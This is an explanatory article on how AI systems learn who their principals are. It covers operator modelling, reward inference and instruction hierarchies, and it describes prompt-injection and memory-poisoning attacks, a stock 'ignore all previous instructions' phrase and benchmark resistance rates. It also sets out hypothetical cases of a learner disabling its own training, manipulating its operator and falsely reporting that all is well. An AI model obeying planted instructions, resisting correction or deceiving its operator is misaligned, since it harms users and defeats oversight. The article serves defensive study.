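# How an AI system learns who its principals are: operator modelling, ontology identification and ambiguity in value learning

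## What the system has to learn about the people it serves

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research that studies systems which infer from data what they should aim for, instead of having the aim written by hand. The data can be labelled examples, instructions, answers to questions, or a record of what somebody did. Such a system's principals are the people or bodies whose instructions or preferences it should serve. The term comes from law, and Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the standard American statement of agency law, which defines a principal as a person who agrees that someone else, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

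Even a small errand requires an assistant program to infer a lot. Suppose a consultant asks one to book her trains "without spending too much". The program searches her mailbox for the dates and also finds a hotel chain's newsletter urging readers to upgrade. It has to treat her request as an instruction and the newsletter only as text. It has to connect her words to its own representation of the world, which may store a train as a row in a timetable but have no entry for "too much". It has to infer what she wants from what she buys, although she sometimes clicks on the wrong ticket. It also has to notice if her past purchases fit two accounts of her wishes that imply different choices about the ticket now on sale.

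The system has to learn who its principals are, what their concepts refer to, what they want given how they behave, and what the data leave open. To settle any of these questions, a designer needs to know which data would single out an answer, and under which assumptions about the people who produced the data. Decision theory addresses a later problem, which is how an agent should choose once its goal is fixed. A program that made those choices perfectly could still spend the consultant's money the way the hotel chain wants.

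### A learner trained on labelled outcomes

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a technical report by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, brought the four questions together. MIRI announced it on 29 January 2015 as the last of six reports on its research agenda (*New report*, 2015). The report begins with why hand-written goals go wrong. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had proposed training a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building a system to maximise the happiness recognised. Soares objects that the easiest way to a high score is to make a vast number of cheap animatronic figures that look happy. Hibbard's goal doesn't specify the size or moral worth of the things it counts, so a powerful optimiser will take both to whatever extreme raises the count. If a programmer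 forbids animatronics, and then drugs, the system will use the easiest method still allowed.

Soares's alternative borrows from image recognition. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in a video, but people can train a program to recognise them. Soares asks whether people could train a system to recognise good outcomes in the same way. The learner he imagines has a world model, a learned representation of how its environment works. It uses the model to predict the outcome of each available action, rates those outcomes, and takes the action whose outcome has the highest rating. It trains on outcomes labelled by how good they are, and each new batch of labels changes the ratings.

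One problem with this design has little to do with how much the system knows. If the system rates animatronics highly and predicts that more training data would lower that rating, removing its learning mechanism may be the best action by its current ratings. Understanding the programmers' intentions would not stop it. Soares points out that people know why natural selection made sex pleasurable and use contraceptives anyway. The design's other problems concern learning itself.

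The labels have to refer to something inside the world model. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model or a person uses to describe the world, and the programmers' ontology may differ from the system's. Ontology identification means finding what the concepts in people's goals refer to inside the world model, and keeping that link when the model changes. A hard-coded link works only until the model improves. In Soares's example, a system is trained to make diamond using labels that count carbon atoms, but its later model of physics doesn't include atoms as basic objects.

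The labelled examples may also leave out cases that matter. Soares retells a classic machine learning parable in which a program learned to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well on the photographs held back for testing but badly on new ones. The photographs with tanks and those without had been taken on different days, one sunny and one cloudy, and the program had learned to tell them apart by brightness. A value learner could make the same mistake. If it is trained on happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are good, since its trainers probably never thought to include a happy-looking machine with a low rating.

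Soares therefore wants the system to find the dimensions on which the training data give little information, and to ask about them. This is called ambiguity identification, and it is hard because the data leave almost everything unspecified. He imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether the people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. The system needs to detect interpretations of the data that differ in cases that matter, but the labels alone do not show which cases those are.

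### The model of the operator

A system that knows a lot about people already has the missing information, and could work out that they care more about brains than about breezes if its designers had built it to use that knowledge. Soares therefore adds a second design, in which the designers mark off part of the world model as the "model of the operator", write explicit rules for extracting preferences from it, and use those preferences to set the ratings. He calls this a "do what I mean" architecture.

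The design gains relevance but creates two problems. First, the part of the world model marked off as the operator has to survive changes in that model, which Soares expects to be drastic. The system may begin by modelling the operator as a simple reward function and end by modelling a fuzzy, changing thing made of cells, which consist of atoms, which arise from quantum fields. The problem of reference therefore arises for a person as it did for a diamond. Second, the system has an incentive to manipulate the operator. If the operator's preferences set the ratings, an action that makes those preferences easier to satisfy will rate well. Designers cannot simply forbid the system to influence the operator, since every clarifying question does that.

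Soares says much less about who the principals are. In his account, the designers choose the operator when they mark off a part of the model, and the system does not learn who the operator is. Near the end he asks whose interests a very powerful system ought to serve, and whether children, animals and future people count, but he leaves these questions to philosophy. A program like the consultant's assistant, however, receives its instructions and everything else as a single stream of text, and nobody has marked off the principal in advance.

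*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's wider research agenda, condenses the other three questions into named technical problems. Its statement of operator modelling is the most demanding. It requires a model of the operator from which preferences can be extracted, and which can also become arbitrarily accurate and represent the operator as a subsystem of the larger world. These requirements are in tension because preferences are easy to read off a crude model that treats the operator as a reward function, but hard to read off an accurate model of a human body and brain.

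Two years later Richard Mallah drew up a map of the whole field, the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), as input for a conference. It lists the three problems as separate research topics:

- Operator modelling stands under the imitation of humans. Mallah takes over the wording of the MIRI agenda, and adds that the extracted preferences should allow continual refinement.
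- Ontology identification stands under realistic world models. Given goals stated in one ontology, and streams of data about the world, the system should find the most appropriate ontology in which to pursue and evaluate those goals. Mallah notes that the person who supplied the goals understands the data only indirectly and incompletely.
- Inductive ambiguity identification stands under the management of uncertainty. A learning system should detect, and report, cases whose classification the training data leave highly underdetermined.

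That last definition concerns single cases, whereas Soares referred to neglected dimensions. The case-by-case version is easier to test. Decision theory is in a different branch of the map, under "Foundations".

"Operator" needs a warning. In this literature it means the human whose preferences the system models. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use it this way when they ask how to align learning systems with the interests of "the operators". Some AI developers' documents use the same word for a company that builds a product on a language model. Such a company is a "deploying business" in what follows, and "operator" always means the person whom the system models. (OpenAI further muddied the water in January 2025 by giving the name Operator to a web-browsing agent.)

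### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The mathematical literature on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour represents those preferences as reward functions, which give each state or outcome a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of someone who is presumably pursuing a reward, and infers the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), for the case where the observed behaviour is optimal.

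Soares regards this as an incomplete version of his operator model, because the formulations he knew defined reward in terms of observations. He imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer, and report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the observations that follow from the second option, even though hardly anyone would prefer its outcome. To capture what the operator cares about, reward has to be defined over states of the world, so the system must first find those states in its world model.

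Every method of this kind also needs a link between what people want and what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the link a behavioural model. One could assume that people always choose the best option, but people make mistakes. A common replacement is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, on which a person picks better options exponentially more often than worse ones:

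$$P(\text{action}) = \frac{\exp(\beta \times \text{value of the action})}{\sum_{\text{all actions}} \exp(\beta \times \text{value})}$$

The sum on the bottom only makes the probabilities add up to one, so $P(\text{action})$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{value})$. Where actions have later consequences, "value" includes the reward the person can expect from then on, as well as the immediate reward. β measures how reliably the person chooses well. When β is zero the choices are random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. With two options the formula reduces to a logistic curve in β times the difference in value, and much of the training of current language models uses this form. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice in reinforcement learning from human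 feedback, where annotators compare pairs of answers and an algorithm fits a reward to their choices. Developers typically hold β fixed, as though all annotators were equally reliable on all comparisons.

The consultant's tickets can show what β does. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of one half that she is hurried and one half that she is thrifty. If she is hurried, the fast train is worth 2 to her and the slow one 0, and if she is thrifty, the fast train is worth 0 and the slow one 1. She then buys the fast ticket.

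If β = 0.5, a hurried customer buys the fast ticket with probability $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{0}) \approx 0.73$, and a thrifty one with probability $e^{0}/(e^{0}+e^{0.5}) \approx 0.38$. Bayes' rule weights each account by the probability of the purchase under it. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel, and the new probability that she is hurried is $0.73/(0.73+0.38) \approx 0.66$. With β = 3, the same steps give 0.95.

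| β | Chance of the fast ticket if hurried | Chance of the fast ticket if thrifty | Probability that she is hurried, after the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.047 | 0.95 |

The purchase is the same in every row, so the difference between 0.66 and 0.95 comes entirely from what the assistant assumed beforehand about how careful she is. If she is thrifty and her finger slipped, the assistant with β = 3 assigns 95 per cent probability to the wrong account. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β does particular harm to the inferred reward.

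The assistant also cannot estimate β from her purchases alone. The formula contains only the product of β and value, so doubling all the values and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning some task on which the rewards are known independently.

### Answers that more data would not give

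The trade-off between β and value is a failure of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it, given the assumptions made. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behaviour does not determine a reward, even when the person behaves optimally in a known environment. First, a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with anything the person does. Second, rescaling a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Third, two substantively different rewards may both make the person's behaviour optimal.

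Under the noisily rational model, the constant reward predicts random choices, so a long run of consistent choices is evidence against it. The model does not help distinguish two non-constant rewards that predict the same choices. Suppose the fast train is also the cheap one on the consultant's usual line, and the hurried and thrifty accounts give the tickets the same difference in value. Both accounts then predict her purchases equally well, so after a thousand purchases the assistant still assigns each a probability of one half.

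Some of this indeterminacy is harmless. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies a person whose hidden reward is added to the stated reward of each task. It treats two hidden rewards as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task, which happens only when they differ by a constant. But the same paper shows that a single task can never narrow the candidates down that far, since infinitely many rewards fit the behaviour observed in it. Skalse and Abate reach a matching result for the standard behavioural models, including the noisily rational one. The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the system uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it, but may not be in a new environment.

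More varied data can help identify a reward when more data of the same kind cannot. For a class of problems with quadratic rewards, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a condition under which the behaviour of two agents who share a reward determines that reward up to a constant. If the condition fails, either no reward fits both agents' behaviour or infinitely many do.

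The consultant's environment changes when the railway raises the price of the fast train, which until then was also the cheap one. The two accounts now recommend different tickets, and her thousand earlier purchases don't help the assistant choose between them. Whether those purchases could ever have distinguished the accounts is a question of identifiability, which a mathematician can answer beforehand from the model and the kind of data. Ambiguity identification is the assistant's own job when the price rises. It has to notice that the accounts it still holds disagree about which ticket to buy, and ask her. Asking the same question a day earlier would have taught it nothing, because both accounts recommended the same ticket.

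## How a language-model assistant tells its principals from other text

The consultant's assistant can learn from her answers only if it can tell her words from everyone else's. Suppose a travel agency built it on an OpenAI model. The model receives the agency's instructions, her request, the emails and web pages it has looked up, and replies from a railway's AI agent, all as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Her "book the cheap one" and the hotel chain's "upgrade today" are made of the same kind of token, so the text needs labels, and the model has to learn to use them.

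### Role markers

The software around the model, rather than the model itself, assigns the labels. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out publicly how the company wants its models to behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role. Messages from OpenAI have the system role, those from the deploying business have the developer role ("developer" is OpenAI's name for a customer who builds on its models), and those from end users have the user role. The model's own earlier replies have the assistant role, and program output, such as a search result, has the tool role. The software then joins the messages into a single sequence, with special tokens marking where each message starts and which role it has.

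These markers mean nothing to a model that has only learned to continue text. Given a question, such a model might continue with more questions. OpenAI therefore fine-tunes its models on conversations in this format, in which the model writes only the assistant's part. From these it can learn to answer a user message instead of extending it. But in most conversations the messages don't conflict, so the model learns little from ordinary examples about whose message to follow when they do.

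### Training on messages that disagree

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a remedy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), they trained models on an unreleased set of synthetic conflicts so that higher-priority instructions would override lower-priority ones.

Two made-up examples show what a model can learn from data of this kind. In the first, the system message asks for answers in English, the user asks for French, and training rewards an English answer. In the second, the system message asks for French, the user asks for English, and training rewards a French answer. A model that obeys the system role gets both right, while one that always prefers English gets the second wrong and one that always obeys the latest request gets both wrong.

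A model that obeys whichever message comes first also fits both examples, because the system message comes first in each. No number of further examples in that order would distinguish this rule from the rule of obeying the system message. This is a failure of identifiability like the one with the consultant's train tickets, and the solution is again more varied data. The two rules give different answers when an application inserts a system message halfway through a conversation, so the training set has to include such cases.

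The content of instructions can mislead the model in the same way. If every low-priority instruction in the training data sounds malicious, a model can score perfectly by refusing malicious-sounding requests, without learning what to do when a web page contains a harmless instruction, such as to answer in French.

Later projects have mostly changed where the training signal comes from. Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced labelled answers with small programs that check whether an answer complies, which makes it easier to produce many examples of conflicts. Several projects from 2026 use reinforcement learning, or train the model to reason about a conflict before it answers.

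### A source label on every token

Role markers appear only at the boundaries between messages. Four hundred words into a newsletter returned by a tool, the model must still keep track that it is reading a tool message. An attacker can also put text that imitates a boundary in a web page, hoping the model will mistake what follows for a new message from a principal.

Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the model's input, in a design called instructional segment embedding. A language model begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the same word gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Their design adds a further learned vector that depends on whether the token came from the system, the user or data:

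$$x_i = e(\text{token}_i) + s(\text{source}_i)$$

Here $e$ gives the vector for the word, $s$ gives the vector for the source, and the model works with their sum, $x_i$. "Upgrade" in the newsletter therefore has a different vector from "upgrade" in the consultant's request before the model processes either. If the newsletter contains an imitation boundary, every newsletter token after it still has the source vector for data.

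The aim is to separate instructions from data, so that text meant only to inform an answer cannot direct it. The vector added to each token makes the token's source easy to read but doesn't rank the sources, so the model still has to learn from conflicts that the user's words outrank the newsletter's. The method also depends entirely on the application to label sources correctly. If a programmer puts web pages into user messages, every token from those pages will have the user's vector.

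### OpenAI's ranking of principals

The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority, and OpenAI trains its models to follow that ranking. Root rules rank highest; they come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them. System instructions, which only OpenAI can give, come next, followed by the deploying business's instructions and then the user's. Guidelines rank lowest. They are defaults that even a hint can override, so a user who asks for the speech of a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Tool outputs, quoted text, images and the model's own earlier messages have no authority.

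To find out which instructions apply, the assistant should first collect the candidates, which are the instructions in the *Model Spec* and all unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each candidate takes the authority of the message that contains it. The assistant then drops a candidate if it conflicts with the wording or the intent of a higher instruction, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if it looks like a mistake. For the consultant's assistant, the result might look like this:

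| Text | Author | Role | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sell only our partner railways' tickets" | Travel agency | Developer | Outranks the consultant |
| "Book my train without spending too much" | Consultant | User | Applies within the agency's limits |
| "Upgrade today" | Hotel chain | Tool | None |
| "The 8.15 is nearly full, choose first class" | Railway's AI agent | Tool | None |
| A colleague's chat log, in quotation marks | Colleague and his assistant | User | None, because she quoted it |

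If the consultant tells the assistant to forget about partner railways and search everywhere, the assistant should still follow the agency's instruction. In one of the document's examples, a business deploys a maths tutor and wants it to give only hints. When a pupil tells the tutor to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints.

The table lists the railway's agent as a source of information, but software can also be a user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's user as the human or AI that makes the initial request for its services. In their example, a chatbot becomes a specialised medical agent's user by passing it a patient's question. The medical agent does not become the chatbot's user if it replies with a question, because it did not start the exchange. By the same reasoning, the consultant's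 assistant is the user of the railway's agent, which may never learn that the consultant exists.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times. An earlier version, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had a single platform level above the developer and the user. OpenAI later split that level into root and system. The ranking above is from October 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users under 18 that December. In March 2026, *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described root and system rules as the hard limits that neither users nor deploying businesses can override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a further update on 18 August 2026, with changes concerning teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance for older models, and candour about a model's limits. OpenAI's list of these changes does not mention the ranking.

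A ranking of roles cannot settle every case, because a principal can give authority to text that has none of its own. A programmer who asks for a new feature usually wants the assistant to follow the instructions in the project's README file, even though the file arrives as tool output. The *Model Spec* leaves this to judgement. An instruction file in the working directory probably deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

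A user message can also contain text the user did not write. In another of the document's examples, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to her team. The last line of the pasted text tells the assistant to search her email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. She used no quotation marks, so going by message role alone, the line has her full authority. The assistant should work out where the article starts and ends, treat it as though she had quoted it, and ask whether she meant the last line.

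### How reliably models follow the ranking

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* summarises two benchmarks from the same year, which found that models from the period often ignored rankings of this sort. In IHEval, Zhang and colleagues found that performance fell sharply when system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs conflicted, and that stating the ranking in the prompt helped little. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues found that models responded more to social cues of authority than to the intended ranking. A model with that weakness might defer to a user who claims to be the travel agency's managing director, even though the claim is only text in a user message.

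The most detailed results come from *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026), which tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, five times each. All three researchers work at HiddenLayer, an AI security company. In some scenarios, the user's request conflicts with the system message. The system message might forbid the word "example", and the user might then ask for it outright or ask for "a couple of examples". In others, the user makes an ordinary request, such as a summary of recent emails, and one of the emails contains an instruction. Some of these take place in simulated workplaces where the model has to choose which tools to use, and where an action such as closing a support ticket has lasting effects within the test.

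A model passes if it keeps to the higher-priority requirement. On average models did so in 84.6 per cent of the conflicts between system and user, and in 69.6 per cent of those between user and tool output. Without a conflict, the average success rates were 96.6 and 98.3 per cent, so models were mostly able to do the tasks and failed because of the competing instruction. (*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of control in six languages, giving a model the higher-priority instruction alone and then adding one that contradicts it.)

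Models varied greatly around these averages. The last two columns below show the share of planted instructions that models resisted without any warning about tool outputs and with a detailed warning in the system message.

| Model | System over user (%) | User over tool (%) | User over tool, no warning (%) | User over tool, detailed warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3 | 97.2 | 93.7 | 99.5 |
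| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 | 31.0 | 88.9 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 71.9 | 61.4 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 | 28.6 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 | 63.4 | 76.2 |

Grok 4.20 nearly always obeyed the system message over the user, yet without a warning it followed more than two thirds of the instructions planted in tool outputs. Across all 32 configurations, obeying the system message correlates with resisting planted instructions (0.83) but does not guarantee it. A detailed warning raised Grok's score for resisting them by 58 percentage points and Qwen's by only 0.1, which complicates IHEval's finding that stating the ranking helps little. Perhaps Grok's training enabled it to recognise untrusted text but not to disregard instructions in it by default, though the scores alone cannot confirm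 that.

Models also resisted some planted instructions much better than others. They refused to close other people's support tickets 94.0 per cent of the time, but when a tool output told them to change the language of their answer, they kept to the right language only 45.9 per cent of the time. One would expect this pattern if the models had learned to refuse instructions that sound dangerous instead of instructions that come from the wrong source. McCauley and colleagues did not test that explanation, and developers may have put more effort into preventing the more harmful failures. Either way, a good record of refusing dangerous instructions is weak evidence that a model has learned which sources to obey.

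Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score against tool outputs is impressive, but it applies only to the benchmark's scenarios, which are built from fixed templates, whereas a determined attacker can rewrite a message after each failure. Refusing to act also counts as a pass in scenarios that only prohibit something, so a high score does not guarantee that the user got what she asked for.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested more directly, in a smaller experiment, whether models use the role at all. It gave eight models conflicting instructions about formatting, wording and style, which a program can check. Some models favoured the system message and some the user. For others, the role of the message had no effect on which instruction they followed. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models favoured the system message more strongly.

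The same study examined Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that usually followed the user's instruction over the system message when the two conflicted. A linear readout of the model's internal activity could predict which instruction it would follow. Shifting that activity in a suitable direction raised the rate at which the model obeyed the system message from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent. Markers and training had therefore produced something inside the model that researchers can detect and alter. But this result comes from one model and four conflicts, and predicting which instruction the model will follow does not show that it represents one author as having the better claim to be obeyed.

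### Role grounding

A model can correctly identify the source of every token and still serve the wrong person. Suppose the consultant writes "put me on the same train as Daniel" and pastes in a chat between her colleague Daniel and his own assistant. In the log, a line marked "user" reads "I always travel first class", and a line marked "assistant" reads "I've booked the 8.15". The whole text is correctly labelled as her user message, because she sent it, but the "user" inside the log is Daniel.

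Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, give this problem a formal statement. They write a preference found in text as a pair $(v, r)$, where $v$ is its content and $r$ is the role that expresses it. A role is only a word, so the agent needs a role-grounding function that takes each role to a principal:

$$\rho: \mathcal{R} \to \mathcal{S}$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of roles that appear in the text, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains all the users and all the agents. (They thus count the agents themselves as principals.) If $\omega(a)$ is the person whom agent $a$ serves, the agent's default grounding is:

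$$\rho_0^a(\text{user}) = \omega(a), \qquad \rho_0^a(\text{assistant}) = a$$

The default is right for the consultant's own messages. In a log forwarded from another agent $a'$, however, "user" refers to $\omega(a')$, the person whom that other agent serves. Applied to Daniel's chat, the two groundings give:

| Line in the log | Default grounding | Correct grounding |
|---|---|---|
| user: "I always travel first class" | The consultant prefers first class | Daniel prefers first class |
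| assistant: "I've booked the 8.15" | Her assistant has booked the 8.15 | Daniel's assistant has booked the 8.15 |

With the default, the assistant might buy an expensive ticket for a woman who asked it not to spend too much, or conclude that it has already booked her train and buy nothing. With the correct grounding, it learns that Daniel will be on the 8.15, the one fact she wanted it to take from the log.

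A source label cannot prevent this mistake because it records that the consultant sent the text, but not whom a word inside the text refers to. The assistant has to work that out from the surrounding words, such as "Daniel" in her request. A developer could train for this with pairs of logs that contain the same line but belong to different people, so that only the context predicts the right answer. If the consultant pastes a log without saying whose it is, the text may fit two readings, and the assistant has to ask her if they lead to different tickets.

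Bu and colleagues test attacks that exploit the default. An agent reads posts by other agents on a simulated social platform and stores what it learns in a memory that lasts between sessions. The attack succeeds if the agent acts on the attacker's preferences as though they were its user's. Across five memory systems and six language models, agents chose the attacker's tool in an average of 92.37 per cent of cases. In a more demanding version, the attack succeeded only if agents also gave that tool private information, which they did in 69.57 per cent of cases. This second rate ranged from 18 to 97 per cent across combinations of model and memory system.

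Every post in these tests recorded which agent had published it, so the agents had source labels. The researchers also had three of the memory systems label each entry as being about their own user or someone else. One assigned 92.4 per cent of the attacker's entries to its own user, and the other two assigned all of them. The systems therefore made the mistake when interpreting the text, before they had to act on it. The researchers also tested two of the systems with entries that named the right person, and the attack then worked only about 9 per cent of the time.

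These posts were designed to mislead, so an innocent chat log may cause the mistake much less often. When it does, the consequences last, because a preference stored in memory can affect every later booking.

### Who is typing

Even correct role grounding identifies "the consultant" only as whoever is using her account. Finding her in a model of the physical world is a further problem. Suppose she leaves her laptop open in a café and a stranger types "book the 8.15, first class". The application correctly gives the message the user role because it came through the user's channel. The word "user" refers to the account holder, as it normally does, but the consultant didn't write the message.

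Bayes' rule shows how much the assistant could learn from the text itself:

$$\frac{P(\text{consultant} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{stranger} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{consultant})}{P(\text{stranger})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{consultant})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{stranger})}$$

If the consultant and the stranger are equally likely to type those words, the last fraction is one, and the message doesn't change the odds. Training can help a model estimate that fraction. For example, the consultant may never travel first class or never use commas, and a model could learn that she would be unlikely to write the message. But a stranger who reads her old messages and imitates them moves the fraction back towards one. If both would send exactly the same text, the model receives the same input either way, and no training would let it tell them apart.

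Training can therefore teach a model to classify text by source, provided that the application labels the text correctly, and it can improve role grounding. It cannot verify a person's identity, which requires evidence from outside the conversation, such as a password or a message to their phone. OpenAI acknowledges a more basic limit in the *Model Spec*. When a business uses an assistant through OpenAI's programming interface, the assistant cannot know whether there is an end user distinct from that business.

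The document's advice for instructions of unclear origin is to ask for confirmation before doing anything with serious consequences. That works for the pasted article, because the woman who pasted it reads the question and can say no, but it fails at the café, where the stranger sees the question on the open laptop and answers yes.

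## Finding the user inside a model of the physical world

For the consultant's assistant, the user is whoever's words arrive through a certain channel, which is why the stranger in the café can answer for her. The standard mathematical model of helping someone has the same weakness. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley introduced it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now often call it an assistance game. A human H and a robot R act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

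$$r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the environment, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $\theta$ is what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over it and revises that distribution as it observes $a^H$. Since both players gain when the robot learns, the human's best action may be one that teaches the robot about $\theta$, even if another action would bring more immediate reward.

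The robot has to learn $\theta$, but the definition of the game gives it the human's actions, $a^H$, already separated from those of the cat and the neighbours. If an engineer wires the sensors so that a neighbour's movements arrive as $a^H$, the robot will learn what the neighbour wants, and more data will only make it more confident.

In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy proposed PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a design in which nobody tells the system who its user is. The system starts from hypotheses about the whole physical universe and locates itself in them. It then looks for the agents who could have prevented it from existing and works out which of them is its user.

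### An operator made of atoms

Soares called for an operator model that would still identify the person once the system described her as atoms. An assistance game doesn't provide one, because the human's action, $a^H$, is a symbol in the game's definition and not an event in the physical world.

Kosoy explained a related problem with most formal models of learning agents in episode 14 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. Their hypotheses describe what the agent will observe next, whereas physics describes particles and fields. The agent therefore has to add "bridge rules" that translate these into the pixels of its camera. The rules are far more complicated than the physics, which is awkward for a learner that is supposed to prefer simple hypotheses.

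In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over an agent's camera. The agent might consider the hypothesis that physics is normal until every pixel turns black, and that a constant of nature then changes. This is only slightly more complicated than normal physics when described in terms of pixels, but it is absurd as a physical theory because it would have to single out one camera in the universe. An agent whose hypotheses are only about pixels also cannot work out who built it, because those hypotheses don't cover anything that happened before its first observation.

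Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, replaces these hypotheses with ones that describe the universe from outside. The agent knows its own source code, looks for places in the hypothetical universe where that code is running, and expects to observe the inputs the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere, the agent can more or less ignore the hypothesis.

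### Which programs are running

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. Mathematics determines what a program outputs, but a reasoner with limited computing power doesn't know every output, so it can consider what would follow if one were different. If the physical world would then look different, the program is running somewhere. For example, if a mathematician has tested whether a huge number is prime and printed the result, the opposite answer would have put different ink on the paper, whereas it would have changed nothing if nobody had ever run the test.

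For a program that can output only 0 or 1, Kosoy and Appel prove an exact result. Let $\phi(0)$ and $\phi(1)$ be the probability distributions over physical states given each output. Then

$$P(\text{program not running}) \le 1 - d_{TV}(\phi(0), \phi(1)),$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0, and nothing else depends on the output. The distance is 0.7, so the program is running with probability at least 0.7. The theory gives no upper bound below one, because a closer look at the world might always reveal traces of the program that a coarser description missed.

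This asymmetry helps the operator survive a change of model. For the theory's purposes a person is a program that takes in observations and produces actions. Kosoy and Appel prove that when a hypothesis becomes more detailed without contradicting the coarser version, the facts about programs that were already certain stay certain, and new ones may join them. A consultant whose program runs in a universe of cells therefore still runs when the same universe is described in atoms. If the new physics contradicts the old, the theorem no longer applies and the system has to search again. It can use the same test, though, since the test does not refer to any particular physics. (Kosoy and Appel also apply the framework to goals about physical things, such as making diamonds.)

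An infra-Bayesian agent represents uncertainty with a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it judges each plan by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it. One reason for using a set is that an agent inside the universe cannot hold a complete model of something larger than itself. The other is that, with a single distribution, the test for whether a program is running counts nearly every program as running.

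### A score for serving a goal

Calculators and thermostats run programs too, so the system needs a way to recognise agents and infer what they want. Kosoy scores how well a program $G$ serves a utility function $U$, a rule that says how good each outcome is:

$$g(G \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[\,U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) \ge U(\lceil G \rceil, G^*)\,\right]$$

- $G^*$ is the policy that $G$ actually follows, meaning what it does in every situation.
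- $\pi$ is an alternative policy, drawn at random from a distribution $\xi$.
- $\lceil G \rceil$ is the program's code, which identifies whose behaviour $\pi$ replaces.
- $U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi)$ is the utility that would result if $G$ followed $\pi$.

The expression in brackets is the event that a random policy does at least as well as the program. The score is 10 if one random policy in 1,024 does so, and 20 if about one in a million does.

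Any program gets a high score for the utility function "do exactly what this program does". Kosoy therefore subtracts $K(U)$, the length in bits of the shortest description of $U$, from the score $g(G \mid U)$. The probability that $G$ is pursuing $U$ is proportional to $2^{\,g(G \mid U) - K(U)}$, and the highest value of $g(G \mid U) - K(U)$ over all $U$ measures how much of an agent $G$ is.

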